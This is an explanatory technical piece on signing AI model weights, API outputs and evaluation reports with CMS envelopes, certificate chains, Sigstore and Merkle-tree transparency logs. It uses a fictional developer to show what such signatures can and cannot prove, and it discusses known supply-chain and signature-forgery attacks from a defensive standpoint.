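# Signed Message Envelopes for AI Provenance: Authenticating Model Weights, Outputs and Evaluation Reports

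## What a signature on an AI artefact would have to show

A digital signature is a short string of data that lets people check who signed a file and whether the file has changed since. The signer creates it by running a calculation on the file with a secret key. Email programs, document readers and operating systems have used such signatures for decades, usually in a signed envelope, which is a data structure that holds the signature, the signer's identity and some statements about the content. The content itself can be inside the envelope or stored separately. The best-known design is the Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS), an internet standard. AI developers have begun to use signed envelopes for their releases because recipients usually cannot check where those releases came from.

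A large language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful text. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, and the released model is one of these checkpoints. Running the weights on a prompt to get an answer is called inference. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's program send a prompt and get text back. Many developers also publish evaluation reports, which give the results of tests, including tests of whether the model will help with dangerous tasks.

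Weights carry no visible mark of their maker. Google (2025), on its security blog, called a model an "uninspectable collection of weights", which an attacker can alter without anyone seeing the difference. Often the attacker doesn't need to alter them. *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, published by the security firm HiddenLayer in May 2026, describes a page on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release. Someone using the account name Open-OSS had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a script that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows machines. The script did this inside a function named as if it verified a checksum. The page reached first place on the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a number that HiddenLayer thinks was almost certainly inflated.

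*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) looked for signed changes in 63,182 model repositories on that site and found them in only 132, or 0.21%. Some large publishers have since started signing their models. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. IBM also publishes signatures for its Granite models.

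API customers can verify less because they never see the weights. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied model substitution, in which a provider serves a different model from the one it names. A provider that bills for Llama-3.1-405B has an incentive to do this because the 70-billion-parameter version needs much less hardware. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial resellers of well-known models, whose addresses appeared in 187 research papers, and tested three of them closely. Of 24 model endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test, which sends crafted questions and compares the answers with those of the genuine model. Fingerprints are probabilistic, so a failure is evidence of substitution but not proof. The gap in quality is harder to dismiss, since Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical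 exam questions through Google's own API and about 37% through all three resellers.

Official providers are not much easier to check. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) scored nine of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on what an outsider can learn from public documents and ordinary API access. An outsider could not confirm for any of the nine that the model answering a request is the one described in the safety documents. API responses name a model, but the provider fills in that field.

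The same study found that seven of the nine providers publish numerical safety results, but only Anthropic names a fixed version of the model it tested. Even Anthropic does so only in part, because some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores across several internal versions. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but does not match these names to the dated versions offered in the API, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The common testing tools also do not protect the results they produce. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google and found that none of them signs its results. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposed common format for testing AI agents, so far produces plain files "that any party in the chain could edit".

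### Digests, keys and certificates

Signing starts with a hash function, which takes a file of any length and returns a string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 32 bytes whether the file is a one-line letter or a film. Some files must share a digest, since there are far more possible files than digests. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US government's specification, requires that nobody be able, with any feasible amount of computing, to find two such files, or to find a file that yields a digest chosen in advance. A digest therefore works as a fingerprint, and two people can check that they have the same file by comparing 32 bytes.

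A digest alone gives no protection against an attacker who controls the web page, because whoever replaces the file can replace the digest printed next to it. The signer needs something that the attacker lacks. That is the private key, a secret number with a mathematically related partner, the public key, which the signer can hand to anyone. Writing $m$ for the file and $H$ for the hash function, the signer computes

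$$d = H(m), \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\, d)$$

and sends $s$, the signature, along with the file. The recipient hashes the file that actually arrived, gets a digest $d'$, and runs

$$\mathrm{Verify}(k_{\text{public}},\, d',\, s).$$

The result is "valid" if $d'$ equals $d$ and the two keys form a pair. Someone with the public key and any number of old signatures, but not the private key, cannot feasibly make a valid signature on a new file.

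A valid signature does not show who made it, because a public key is only a number. NIST points out that anyone can generate a pair of keys, sign a message and claim that the President of the United States signed it. The signature will still verify. A certificate links a public key to a named person, organisation or process, and a certificate authority signs it after checking the name. The recipient's software holds the public keys of the authorities it trusts and uses them to check the certificate. The recipient therefore has to verify the signature and also establish whose key made it, which depends on how carefully the authority checked the name.

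A valid signature shows only that someone able to use the private key made it. This key holder is normally, but not necessarily, the party named in the certificate.

### Four claims under one word

People who write about signed models say that signatures establish "provenance", but they don't all mean the same thing by it. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026), a signature proves provenance in the sense that a file came from whoever holds the signing key. CoSAI uses the word to mean that a model came out of a stated process with stated inputs. A signature is good evidence for only the first. It helps to distinguish four meanings of the word.

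| Claim | What it asserts | What a valid signature contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | The bytes are the ones the signer signed | Direct evidence, through the digest |
| Origin | A named party issued them | Direct evidence, as good as the certificate and the secrecy of the key |
| Process | Somebody made them in a stated way from stated inputs | The signer's word |
| Truth | What they say is so | The signer's word |

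The break after the second row follows from the formulas above. A signature depends only on a digest and a private key, so the check fails if someone changes one bit of the file or signs with a different key. The calculation doesn't use the file's history. If a developer signs the sentence "we trained this model only on licensed text", the signature is valid whether or not the sentence is true.

Liu and Tsai give the example of quantized models, which many people run. Quantizing a model stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine, and a third party usually does it. That party could sign the result to show who issued it, but the signature would be just as valid if the signer had planted a hidden flaw in the file. The developer's signature on the original weights doesn't help either, because nothing in the two signatures connects the two files. To connect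 them, someone else would have to repeat the conversion and get the same digest.

A statement about process can be false, like any other, but it has its own row because a sceptic can sometimes check it. If the process is repeatable and the inputs are available, the sceptic can run it again and compare the outputs byte for byte. A statement that a model is safe for some use can't be checked this way, so somebody has to examine the model.

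Most published models come with no process claim to sign. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) covers 1,922,385 Hugging Face models, of which 7.1% have a declared training dataset and 29.6% have a named base model.

CoSAI acknowledges that the last two claims depend on trust in the signer. Each of its model claims ends with the words "as attested by identity A", and the recipient is expected to decide first whether to believe A. If A turns out to have made a false claim, the recipient trusts A less next time. Losing that trust matters to a company that wants repeat business, and a signature adds to the deterrent because the company will find it hard to disown the statement later. But the company loses trust only after someone has discovered the falsehood by other means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates test results that a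 developer reports about its own model as giving "very little confidence" on their own. If the developer signs such a report, the recipient still has only the developer's word for the results.

Even to verify an artefact's origin, the recipient must know which signer to expect. The files on the counterfeit Privacy Filter page would have passed an integrity check, since users received exactly what the attacker had uploaded. The attacker could also have signed them under the name Open-OSS, with a matching certificate. A signature would have helped only users who required the signer to be OpenAI. IBM's instructions, on its *Signature verification* page, address this by having the user enter the expected identity, an IBM email address, before the software checks anything.

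### One model and three people who need to check it

The examples below use a fictional developer, Aldermoor. It releases a model with 400 billion parameters (individual weights), about the size of the real Llama-3.1-405B. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 800 GB, which Aldermoor splits into 160 files of 5 GB. It also serves the model through an API. In a published evaluation report, Aldermoor states that the model refused 970 of 1,000 requests for help with dangerous tasks.

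The downloader has the easiest position. She fetches 160 files, possibly from a mirror site that Aldermoor does not run, and needs to know that Aldermoor released them and that none of their 6.4 trillion bits has changed since. These are claims of origin and integrity. The files stay on her disk, so she can hash them as often as she likes, and the 160 digests total 5,120 bytes. If she fetches a quantized copy that someone else made, she also needs a process claim.

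The API customer holds a few hundred words of text, which Aldermoor could sign. The signature would be useful to a customer who buys through a reseller, because a reseller running a cheaper model has no Aldermoor key with which to sign its output. But the customer wants to know that the words came from those 800 GB of weights. That is a claim about how the text was produced, in a few seconds of computing on machines he will never see. If Aldermoor itself sends his request to a smaller model, its signature on the answer is still valid. Abraham and Bucknall also point out that a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing the weights, through its standing instructions to the model or the filters around it.

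According to a draft by Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, no production service signs each answer and ties it to a particular model version. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which covers a meeting about verifying AI development, reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype that signs outputs so they can be attributed to a specific set of weights.

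The outside evaluator, who starts from the report, needs to know that nobody has edited it since Aldermoor issued it, which a signature can show. She also needs to know which checkpoint Aldermoor tested, whether it is the one in the 160 files and the one now behind the API, and whether the figure of 970 is true. She can run her own tests, but like the API customer, she needs a way to tell which model is answering her. If the report included a digest of the weights, a downloader could hash her files and check whether the report covers them. This wouldn't help the API customer, who has no weights to hash.

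The three artefacts also place different demands on the signer. The weights are enormous, but Aldermoor signs them only once, whereas answers are tiny and a busy service may produce millions a day. A report is an ordinary document, but it is of little use unless it reliably identifies something else. CMS and related formats were developed for letters, contracts and programs, where the recipient has the whole content and mostly wants to know who sent it. Can one envelope design, with the same fields for a digest, statements about the content and the signer's identity, give all three of these people what they need when each key holder is a company with a stake in the outcome?

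## How a CMS signed container works

CMS began as a way of protecting email. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, researchers working with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, designed Privacy-Enhanced Mail, a scheme for signing and encrypting text messages. RSA Laboratories wrote a more general container, PKCS #7, and published version 1.5 in November 1993. The IETF adopted it, renamed it CMS and issued it in 1999 as Request for Comments (RFC) 2630. *Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS)* (Housley, 2009), published as RFC 5652, is the third revision and the current version. Email programs use CMS for S/MIME, the standard for signed and encrypted mail. Microsoft's Authenticode, which signs Windows programs, uses PKCS #7, and signed PDF documents usually contain either PKCS #7 or CMS.

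The standard also has an encryption type, EnvelopedData. The sender encrypts the content with a random key and then encrypts that key separately for each recipient. This hides the content but doesn't show who sent it. Aldermoor wants strangers to read its weights and know where they came from, so it needs SignedData, which leaves the content readable. A sender who wants both secrecy and proof of origin can put one container inside the other.

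### The fields

A SignedData container has the following layout, leaving out version numbers.

```
SignedData
  digestAlgorithms       hash functions the signers used
  encapContentInfo
    eContentType         what kind of content this is
    eContent             the content itself (optional)
  certificates           (optional)
  crls                   revocation data (optional)
  signerInfos            one entry per signature
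    sid                  which certificate or key to check against
    digestAlgorithm      hash function
    signedAttrs          signed attributes (optional)
    signatureAlgorithm   signature scheme
    signature
    unsignedAttrs        unsigned attributes (optional)
```

Software writes each field as a tag (the type of value), a length and the value itself. Fields that specify things such as a hash function or content type hold an object identifier, which is a sequence of integers assigned by some authority. The identifier for plain data is 1.2.840.113549.1.7.1. Plain data can be any bytes, and the receiving program must determine how to interpret them. More specific types, such as firmware packages and PDF files, have their own identifiers.

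The list of hash functions comes before the content so that a recipient can process the container in one pass. The recipient's software reads in the list that it needs SHA-256, hashes the content as it streams past, and reaches the signatures at the end. Housley mentions content stored on tapes as one reason for this order. It is equally useful for model weights, since reading 800 GB twice is slow.

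The certificates field should hold enough certificates to link each signer to an authority the recipient already trusts, although the standard allows more or fewer. The revocation field holds lists of certificates that an authority has withdrawn. The signer's signature covers neither field, but the authority signs each certificate and each list, so an attacker can remove one but can't forge one. *Using Cryptographic Message Syntax (CMS) to Protect Firmware Packages* (Housley, 2005) relies on the revocation field being outside the signer's signature. A manufacturer signs firmware long before a device loads it, so any revocation list it included would be stale. Someone further down the delivery path can insert a fresh list without invalidating the signature.

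The rest of the container consists of SignerInfo entries, one for each signature. Each entry's signer identifier (sid) refers to a certificate, either by the issuing authority's name and a serial number or by a key identifier.

### Computing the signature

If the signer has nothing to add to the content, the software hashes the content and signs the digest, as in the formulas given earlier. Usually the signer does have something to add, such as the date. The software then puts the content's digest $h$ into a set of signed attributes $A$, together with the content type and any other statements, and signs the set:

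$$h = H(\text{content}), \qquad A = \{\text{content type},\ h,\ \ldots\}, \qquad s = \mathrm{Sign}(k_{\text{private}},\, H(\mathrm{DER}(A))).$$

The signature now covers the attributes, and it protects the content only because one of the attributes is the content's digest.

DER (Distinguished Encoding Rules) allows exactly one way to write a given value as bytes. CMS permits looser rules in the rest of the container, but under those rules two programs could write the same attributes differently and get different digests. With DER, every program produces the same bytes, so a recipient can verify a signature over attributes that her software doesn't recognize.

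Signed attributes are optional if the content is plain data and required for any other content type. When present, they must include the content type and the digest.

### Checking it

A recipient's software goes through these steps for a signature with signed attributes:

1. It reads the content type, picks a SignerInfo entry and finds the certificate that the entry points to.
2. It hashes the content. Embedded content is in the eContent field. Detached content is a separate file that the recipient has to supply.
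3. It compares the result with the digest in the signed attributes.
4. It compares the content type in the signed attributes with the one in the eContentType field.
5. It encodes the signed attributes in DER, hashes them and checks the signature with the public key from the certificate.
6. It checks that the certificate is genuine and belongs to the expected party, a procedure that RFC 5652 leaves to other standards.

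Without signed attributes there is nothing to compare, and the software checks the signature directly against the content's digest.

If one byte of a signed file changes on a mirror site, the digest that the downloader's software computes no longer matches the one in the attributes, and the software rejects the file before checking the signature. An attacker could rewrite the digest in the attributes to match his altered file, but the attributes would then encode to different bytes, and the signature would fail unless he had the private key to sign them again.

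All of this depends on the recipient hashing the content it received. Housley forbids recipients to rely on any digest that the sender computed. A program that checked only the signature over the attributes, without hashing the content, would accept any content.

The signer follows the same steps for detached content, computing the signature as though the content were inside the container, so anyone can later remove the content or put it back without a new signature. This is convenient for a 5 GB file, because the container without it is typically a few kilobytes. However, RFC 5652 has no field for the file's name or location, so somebody has to match each signature to the right file. If Aldermoor signed its 160 files separately, an attacker could swap two of them along with their signatures, or insert a signed file from an earlier release, and every signature would still be valid.

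### What the attributes add

The content-type attribute protects the label that states what type of content the container holds. Without signed attributes, the signature covers only the content's bytes, so an attacker could change the label. Bytes that are harmless as a text document might be dangerous as a command. Including the type in the signed attributes stops this attack because the outer label must then match the signed copy.

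The signing-time attribute gives the time at which the signer, in Housley's word, "purportedly" signed. The standard doesn't require this time to be correct and leaves recipients to decide whether to believe it. If Aldermoor ran its safety tests a week after releasing the model, it could set its clock back and sign a report dated the day before the release, and the signature would still be valid. Showing when someone signed requires a timestamp from a third party.

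The signature doesn't cover the signer identifier, the field that points to the signer's certificate. *Enhanced Security Services (ESS) Update* (Schaad, 2007) describes an attack this allows. If an authority revokes one person's certificate and later issues a new one with the same public key to somebody else, an attacker can edit the signer identifier to point to the new certificate. The signature is still valid because the key is the same, but the recipient sees the wrong name. To prevent this, the signer includes a signing-certificate attribute, which contains a digest of the intended certificate, among the signed attributes.

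A recipient can then get four results:

| | Certificate digest matches | Certificate digest does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Signature valid | Accept | Right key but wrong certificate: look for another certificate with the same key, and reject if there is none |
| Signature invalid | Someone has altered the signature: reject | Altered signature or wrong certificate: find the certificate that matches the digest and try again |

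The original attribute allowed only the hash function SHA-1, which researchers were already breaking. Schaad's update, RFC 5035, lets the signer use other hash functions.

The signature doesn't cover unsigned attributes, so anyone can add, change or delete them. The best-known example is the countersignature, a second party's signature over the bytes of the first signature. It has to be an unsigned attribute because it can only be created after the first signature. A countersignature has the same structure as a SignerInfo, so it can have its own signed attributes, including a signing time, and its own countersignature.

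A countersigner doesn't need to see the content. If the outside evaluator countersigned Aldermoor's report, she would show that she had Aldermoor's signature, but not that she had opened the report. An attacker can delete a countersignature without leaving a trace, so a recipient who needs one has to reject any message that lacks it.

### Several signers in one container

Several signers can also sign the same content independently. Each one hashes it, attaches their own attributes, signs, and adds a SignerInfo entry to the list. Aldermoor and an auditor could sign the same report this way, weeks apart and with different hash functions. The auditor's signature would then cover the report itself, which makes this a better choice than a countersignature if she is meant to vouch for what the report says.

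No signature in the list covers the others, so anyone can delete the auditor's entry and leave the recipient with a valid report signed by Aldermoor alone. RFC 5652 has no field for requiring both signatures, so an application that needs this rule has to define and enforce it.

One signer can also appear more than once. Housley's example is a signer who uses both RSA and ECDSA signatures so that recipients whose software supports only one can still check the message. A developer moving to signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers might do the same. By default, a recipient needs only one valid signature from a signer, so an attacker who can break the older scheme can still deceive recipients who accept it.

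The list of signers can be empty. People use such containers, with no content and no signatures, to distribute certificates. Software that only looks for invalid signatures, without requiring a valid one, would find nothing wrong with such a container.

### A signature on something nobody signed

A CMS signature covers the encoded signed attributes if there are any, and the content otherwise. The signature itself doesn't record which case applies, and *ForgedAttributes* (Strenzke, 2023) showed that an attacker can exploit this without knowing the private key.

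Suppose Aldermoor signs a message $M$ with attributes $A$. The attacker deletes the attributes from the container, deletes $M$, and inserts the encoded attributes as the new content:

$$M' = \mathrm{DER}(A), \qquad \text{no attributes}, \qquad s \text{ unchanged}.$$

The recipient's software finds no attributes, so it hashes the content and gets $H(M') = H(\mathrm{DER}(A))$, the digest that Aldermoor signed. The signature is therefore valid for $M'$, a message that Aldermoor never meant to send. Strenzke wrote a short program that makes the change, and the forgery was accepted by both OpenSSL, one of the most widely used cryptographic libraries, and the Java library BouncyCastle.

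The attacker has little control over what $M'$ contains. It is a short run of binary codes with a digest in the middle and at least 17 mostly fixed bytes before the digest. The attacker could influence the digest by getting Aldermoor to sign a message he had prepared, but Strenzke estimates that choosing just eight bytes of the digest would take about $2^{63}$ hash calculations. Anyone who received $M'$ in place of a weights file would get an error when loading it. Strenzke expects few systems to be seriously vulnerable. He thinks a badly written firmware loader might crash on the forged file, but he is more worried about systems that put detached signatures on unstructured secrets such as access tokens, because almost any string of bytes could be a genuine token.

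The attack also works in reverse, and this version lets the attacker choose the message. He picks any content $M^*$ and writes matching attributes $A^*$, including the digest of $M^*$. He then gets the victim to sign $\mathrm{DER}(A^*)$ as an ordinary file, with no attributes. Finally, he moves the signed bytes into the attributes field and inserts $M^*$ as the content, which produces a valid signature on $M^*$.

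To do this he needs a signer who will sign a stranger's bytes without adding attributes. Most signers won't, but an AI company plausibly might. Suppose Aldermoor let customers upload fine-tuned models and signed the uploads as raw files, with the same key it uses for its own releases. A customer could upload a hundred or so carefully chosen bytes and get Aldermoor's signature on any weights they liked. A service that signed only chat answers would be harder to abuse, because the encoded attributes always contain byte sequences that are invalid in UTF-8, the usual text encoding.

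*Best Practices for Signed Attributes in CMS SignedData* (Van Geest and Strenzke, 2026) proposes rules to deal with both attacks. New uses of SignedData must not label their content as plain data. Every other content type requires signed attributes, so a recipient knows something is wrong if they are missing. The recipient must check that the attributes are present and that the content type is the expected one. For email-style content, the draft creates a new type, mimeData, to replace plain data.

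These rules don't help if the same key also signs attribute-free messages elsewhere. The customer in the example could get his bytes signed by the upload service and use the result against users who check Aldermoor's releases correctly. The draft therefore tells protocol designers to warn about shared keys, and suggests using a separate key or screening everything the key signs.

The draft is more lenient with older systems. S/MIME uses the plain-data type and only recommends signed attributes, so email programs that began requiring them might reject legitimate mail from older software. The draft suggests that such systems switch to another content type at their next major revision. Until then, a recipient can check whether a message without signed attributes has the exact form of a set of signed attributes, and reject it if so. Hardly any genuine message would fail this check, although someone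 could deliberately submit one that does, causing errors that are hard to trace.

Requiring signed attributes removes a protection that some newer signature schemes offer, as Van Geest and Strenzke acknowledge. These schemes, such as SLH-DSA, mix a random string into the hash before signing. They remain secure even if an attacker can find two files with the same digest, because he can't predict the string. But the digest in the signed attributes is an ordinary hash without a random string, so an attacker who found two such files could get one of them signed and substitute the other, whichever scheme the signer used.

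Not everyone at the IETF thought the problem was urgent. In *EUF-CMA for CMS SignedData*, slides for a March 2025 meeting, Van Geest and Strenzke record a colleague's question, "Are there actual practical attacks?" In their 2026 draft, they concede that the attacks may be "only narrowly applicable" but argue that they can't be ignored because so many systems use CMS, including private ones that nobody can inspect. LAMPS, the IETF working group responsible for CMS, adopted the proposal in November 2025 under the title *Best Practices for CMS SignedData with Regards to Signed Attributes*. The third revision is dated 14 September 2026. On 10 November, it was waiting for the responsible area director, a senior IETF official, to let it proceed. If the IETF approves the draft, it will amend RFC 5652.

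### An envelope for Aldermoor's weights

Aldermoor would be starting a new use of CMS, so it would be sensible to follow the draft by using its own content type, always including signed attributes, and keeping a key that signs nothing else. To stop anyone swapping files, it could sign a single manifest listing the 160 file names and their digests. The manifest would be a few kilobytes long and could sit inside the envelope while the weights stay outside.

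| Part of the envelope | What Aldermoor would put there | Does CMS have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Content type | "Model manifest" | The field exists, but this type needs a new identifier |
| Content | 160 file names and digests | Yes |
| Message digest | SHA-256 digest of the manifest | Yes, signed attribute |
| Signing time | Release date, by Aldermoor's clock | Yes, signed attribute |
| Signing certificate | Digest of Aldermoor's certificate | Yes, signed attribute |
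| Model name and version | The name of the release and a version number | No, though firmware has something similar |
| Parent model | Digest of the parent's manifest | No |
| Training run | Digest of a training record | No |
| Countersignature | An outside party's signature over Aldermoor's | Yes, unsigned attribute |

IANA, which keeps the internet's registries of code numbers, lists 62 attributes for S/MIME and CMS, a few of them obsolete. None is for a model's name, its parent or its training run. Signers can use one of them, the commitment-type attribute, to state what they mean by signing. Its six registered choices include proof of origin, proof of approval and proof of creation. Aldermoor could select "proof of creation", but none of the six covers how it created the model.

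Firmware is the closest precedent for signed weights. Both are large blocks of binary data that users can't inspect and that have to come from the right company. Housley's firmware profile requires signed attributes for the package's name and the types of hardware it runs on, and a device must reject any package that doesn't list its hardware type. The name can include a version number, and a new package can mark an older version as "stale" so that devices don't go back to it. A developer that found a dangerous flaw in a released model might want to mark that version as stale too, but this would work only if the software that loads the model kept a record of stale versions, as devices are meant to under the firmware profile.

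Firmware packages can also list dependencies, which are other packages that must be present for them to run. A fine-tuned model runs without its parent, so the parent model is not a dependency and belongs in a separate field. That field should hold a digest and not just a name, since two different sets of weights can easily have the same name.

Defining the missing attributes would be technically easy, because CMS lets anyone create new ones, but getting them into the official list might be harder. Under the IETF's *Object Identifier Registry for the S/MIME Mail Security Working Group*, an expert must check that new entries are "strongly related" to that group's work, and it isn't obvious that a field for training runs would qualify. Aldermoor could avoid this review by getting a company number from IANA, which assigns them first come, first served, and numbering its own attributes under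 it. But then only software written to recognise those numbers could interpret the attributes. Under the firmware profile, devices are supposed to ignore signed attributes they don't recognise, and a general-purpose checker that did the same would report a valid signature without mentioning the parent model.

Aldermoor could also put the model's name, parent and training run in the manifest rather than in attributes. The signature would still cover them, and only the content type would need to be registered. Recipients would still need software that can read the manifest, so developers would have to agree on its format. Newer envelope formats for model files mostly put this information in the manifest.

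## Establishing who signed and when

After a recipient's software verifies the signature on Aldermoor's manifest, it must still identify the key's owner. The main rules for this are in the IETF's RFC 5280 (2008).

### Following the chain

The software follows a chain of certificates. In the usual chain for a website, a root authority, whose certificate comes with the browser, signs the certificate of an intermediate authority, and the intermediate signs the site's certificate (Hurst, 2026, *Why your CA is about to have a busy December*). Signed files use the same arrangement. If Aldermoor buys a certificate, its envelope should contain that certificate and the intermediate's, and the recipient's software should already have the root's.

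Working down from the root, the software checks that each certificate meets these conditions:

1. The key in the certificate above verifies its signature, and the issuer's name matches the name in the certificate above.
2. Today's date falls between its start and end dates.
3. The authority that issued it has not withdrawn it.
4. Unless it is the last in the chain, it carries a mark that lets its holder issue certificates.
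5. Its permitted uses cover what the signer did with the key.

In 2002 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike found that Internet Explorer ignored the mark that lets a certificate's holder issue other certificates, so anyone with a certificate for one website could issue a working certificate for any other. Stealing an intermediate's key has the same effect. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that a thief with a site's own key can impersonate only that site, while a thief with an intermediate's key can sign certificates for every site.

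RFC 5280 lists six specific purposes for a key, including email protection, code signing and timestamping. None is for signing model weights, so a developer would probably choose code signing.

Recipients trust the root because the maker of their browser or operating system put it on a list, not because another authority vouches for it. Programs that load model weights usually have no such list, so Aldermoor would have to tell its users which root to expect, and do so somewhere an attacker can't edit.

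Certificates expire, which limits how long someone who finds a lost key can use it. This works for websites, because visitors check a site's certificate only while they are connecting. But someone may download Aldermoor's weights ten years after the release, and software that compared the expired certificate with the download date would reject a genuine signature.

Revocation causes a similar problem. An authority can withdraw a certificate early by adding its serial number to a public list or by reporting it as revoked when queried. According to BagheeraAltered's cybersecurity newsletter, OpenAI had its macOS signing certificate revoked in 2026 after the automated workflow that signed its Mac apps downloaded a malicious version of the Axios library on 31 March. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had reached user data or internal systems, but a revocation like this still casts doubt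 on everything the key has signed. The authority can publish the date from which it considers the key unsafe, so that recipients can go on accepting older signatures. However, a thief with the key can put any date in the signing-time attribute, so the recipient needs a date from someone other than the signer.

### Whose name belongs in the certificate

The name at the end of the chain could identify a company, a team, an employee or a piece of software. The choice affects what a verifier can conclude.

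| Name in the certificate | What a verifier learns | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Aldermoor's key signed this, so Aldermoor will find it hard to disown | Anyone inside with access to the key could have signed |
| Team | A particular group signed, such as the safety testers | Outsiders can't check what the team is or whether it still exists |
| Employee | One accountable person signed | Outsiders can't tell whether that person had permission, and people leave |
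| Automated pipeline | The file came out of a particular build or training job | Whoever can edit the job, or what it downloads, can get a signature |
| Model version | Very little | A version can't hold a key, and an authority has no way to check the name |

A model version belongs in the signed manifest, where Aldermoor makes the claim itself. For weights, the most informative signer name is probably that of a pipeline that visibly belongs to the company. A pipeline's certificate can identify the exact revision of the script that ran, which gives an investigator a starting point. It doesn't prove how Aldermoor trained the model, because the script could have loaded finished weights from a disk and signed those. For an evaluation report, the name of a team or employee is more informative because people take responsibility for its conclusions.

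### A certificate for a year or for ten minutes

Under the traditional scheme, Aldermoor generates a key pair, ideally inside a hardware device that never releases the private key. It sends the public key to an authority along with evidence that the company exists and that the applicant works for it. The authority checks the evidence, perhaps by telephone, and issues a certificate that lasts a year or more. Aldermoor can then sign anything without contacting anyone. It has to guard the private key for as long as the certificate is valid, and if the key leaks, it has to notice and ask the authority to revoke the certificate.

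Sigstore, an open-source project that runs a free public signing service, does away with the long-lived key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced version 1.0 of a model-signing tool, recommends this method as the default for machine learning. It works as follows:

1. Aldermoor's training pipeline generates a new key pair in memory.
2. The pipeline gets a token from a login provider or from the platform it runs on. The token is a short signed message that identifies the pipeline.
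3. The pipeline sends the token and the public key to Sigstore's certificate authority, which checks the token and issues a certificate valid for about ten minutes.
4. The pipeline signs the manifest and sends the signature, the digest and the certificate to a public transparency log.
5. The log returns a proof that it has recorded the entry. The pipeline stores this proof with the model and deletes the private key.

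A downloader's software later checks the certificate chain up to Sigstore's root, the proof from the log, and evidence that the signing took place within the certificate's ten-minute lifetime, so it doesn't matter that the certificate has since expired. The downloader must also tell the software which identity to expect and which login provider should have vouched for it, because a careless provider could issue a token for somebody else's email address.

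Aldermoor no longer has a key that a thief could use for a year, and it has little need for revocation. However, an attacker who takes over the pipeline or the login account can get new, genuine certificates at any time. Once Aldermoor discovers this, it has no certificate left to revoke, so it must tell users which log entries to reject. The traditional scheme depends on the authority and on Aldermoor's care with its key, while Sigstore's depends on the login provider, the certificate authority and the log. Sigstore also permanently publishes the signer's identity and the fact that something was signed that day, which a company preparing a secret release may not want.

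### How a transparency log works

A log operator could keep a list of signatures and promise not to change it, but then people would have to trust the operator. A transparency log lets them check by arranging the entries in a Merkle tree. The log hashes each entry $e_i$ to get a leaf, hashes the leaves in pairs, and continues upwards until one digest, the root, is left:

$$h_i = H(\mathtt{00} \,\|\, e_i), \qquad n = H(\mathtt{01} \,\|\, \text{left} \,\|\, \text{right}).$$

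The symbol $\|$ means joining strings end to end. The bytes 00 and 01 prevent anyone from presenting an internal node as an entry, a confusion much like the one Strenzke exploited in CMS. With eight entries, the tree looks like this:

```
                     root
               /              \
          n1234                n5678
         /     \              /     \
      n12       n34        n56       n78
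     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    h1   h2   h3   h4    h5   h6   h7   h8
```

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries. Changing any entry changes its leaf and every node above it, including the root.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree without listing the others. For entry 3, the log supplies h4, n12 and n5678. The verifier hashes entry 3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get n34, combines n12 with n34 to get n1234, and combines n1234 with n5678. If this gives the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. The proof needs about $\log_2 N$ digests for $N$ entries, so proving inclusion in a log with a billion entries takes 30 digests, or 960 bytes.

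A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries. Suppose someone saved the root $H(\mathtt{01} \,\|\, n_{1234} \,\|\, n_{56})$ when the log had six entries. The log later supplies $n_{1234}$, $n_{56}$ and $n_{78}$. The verifier combines $n_{1234}$ with $n_{56}$ and compares the result with the saved root. Then she combines $n_{56}$ with $n_{78}$, combines $n_{1234}$ with the result, and compares the final hash with the new root. If both match, the first six entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order.

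Someone still has to check the log's entries. Aldermoor could run a monitor, a program that reads every new entry, to watch for its own name. An entry that Aldermoor didn't make would mean that an attacker, a rogue employee or a careless authority had produced a signature in its name. A rogue insider can still pass off new models as the company's own, and users who verify such a model will accept it until someone notices the entry and warns them. The claim in Sigstore's announcement that the log prevents this is too strong.

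An evaluator can use the log to detect backdating without trusting Aldermoor's clock or the log operator's. If Aldermoor sets its clock back so that a late safety report appears to predate the release, an evaluator who saved the log's root on release day can ask for proof that the report was in that tree. Nobody can supply this proof, because doing so would require finding two inputs with the same digest.

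A dishonest operator could try to keep two trees, showing the evaluator one with an embarrassing entry and everyone else one without it. It could never produce a consistency proof between them, so the evaluator and the other users would discover the deception as soon as they compared roots. In practice ordinary users don't compare roots, so some logs rely on witnesses, independent parties that check each new root for consistency and sign it.

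Aldermoor might also give the evaluator a cautious model as "version 2" and release a different one under the same name. If the evaluator and a downloader both insist on a log entry, the log will contain two digests signed by Aldermoor. But an ordinary Sigstore entry holds a digest and a certificate, with no field for the model's name, so a monitor couldn't tell that Aldermoor had used one name for both. To find out, the evaluator and the downloader would have to compare their digests.

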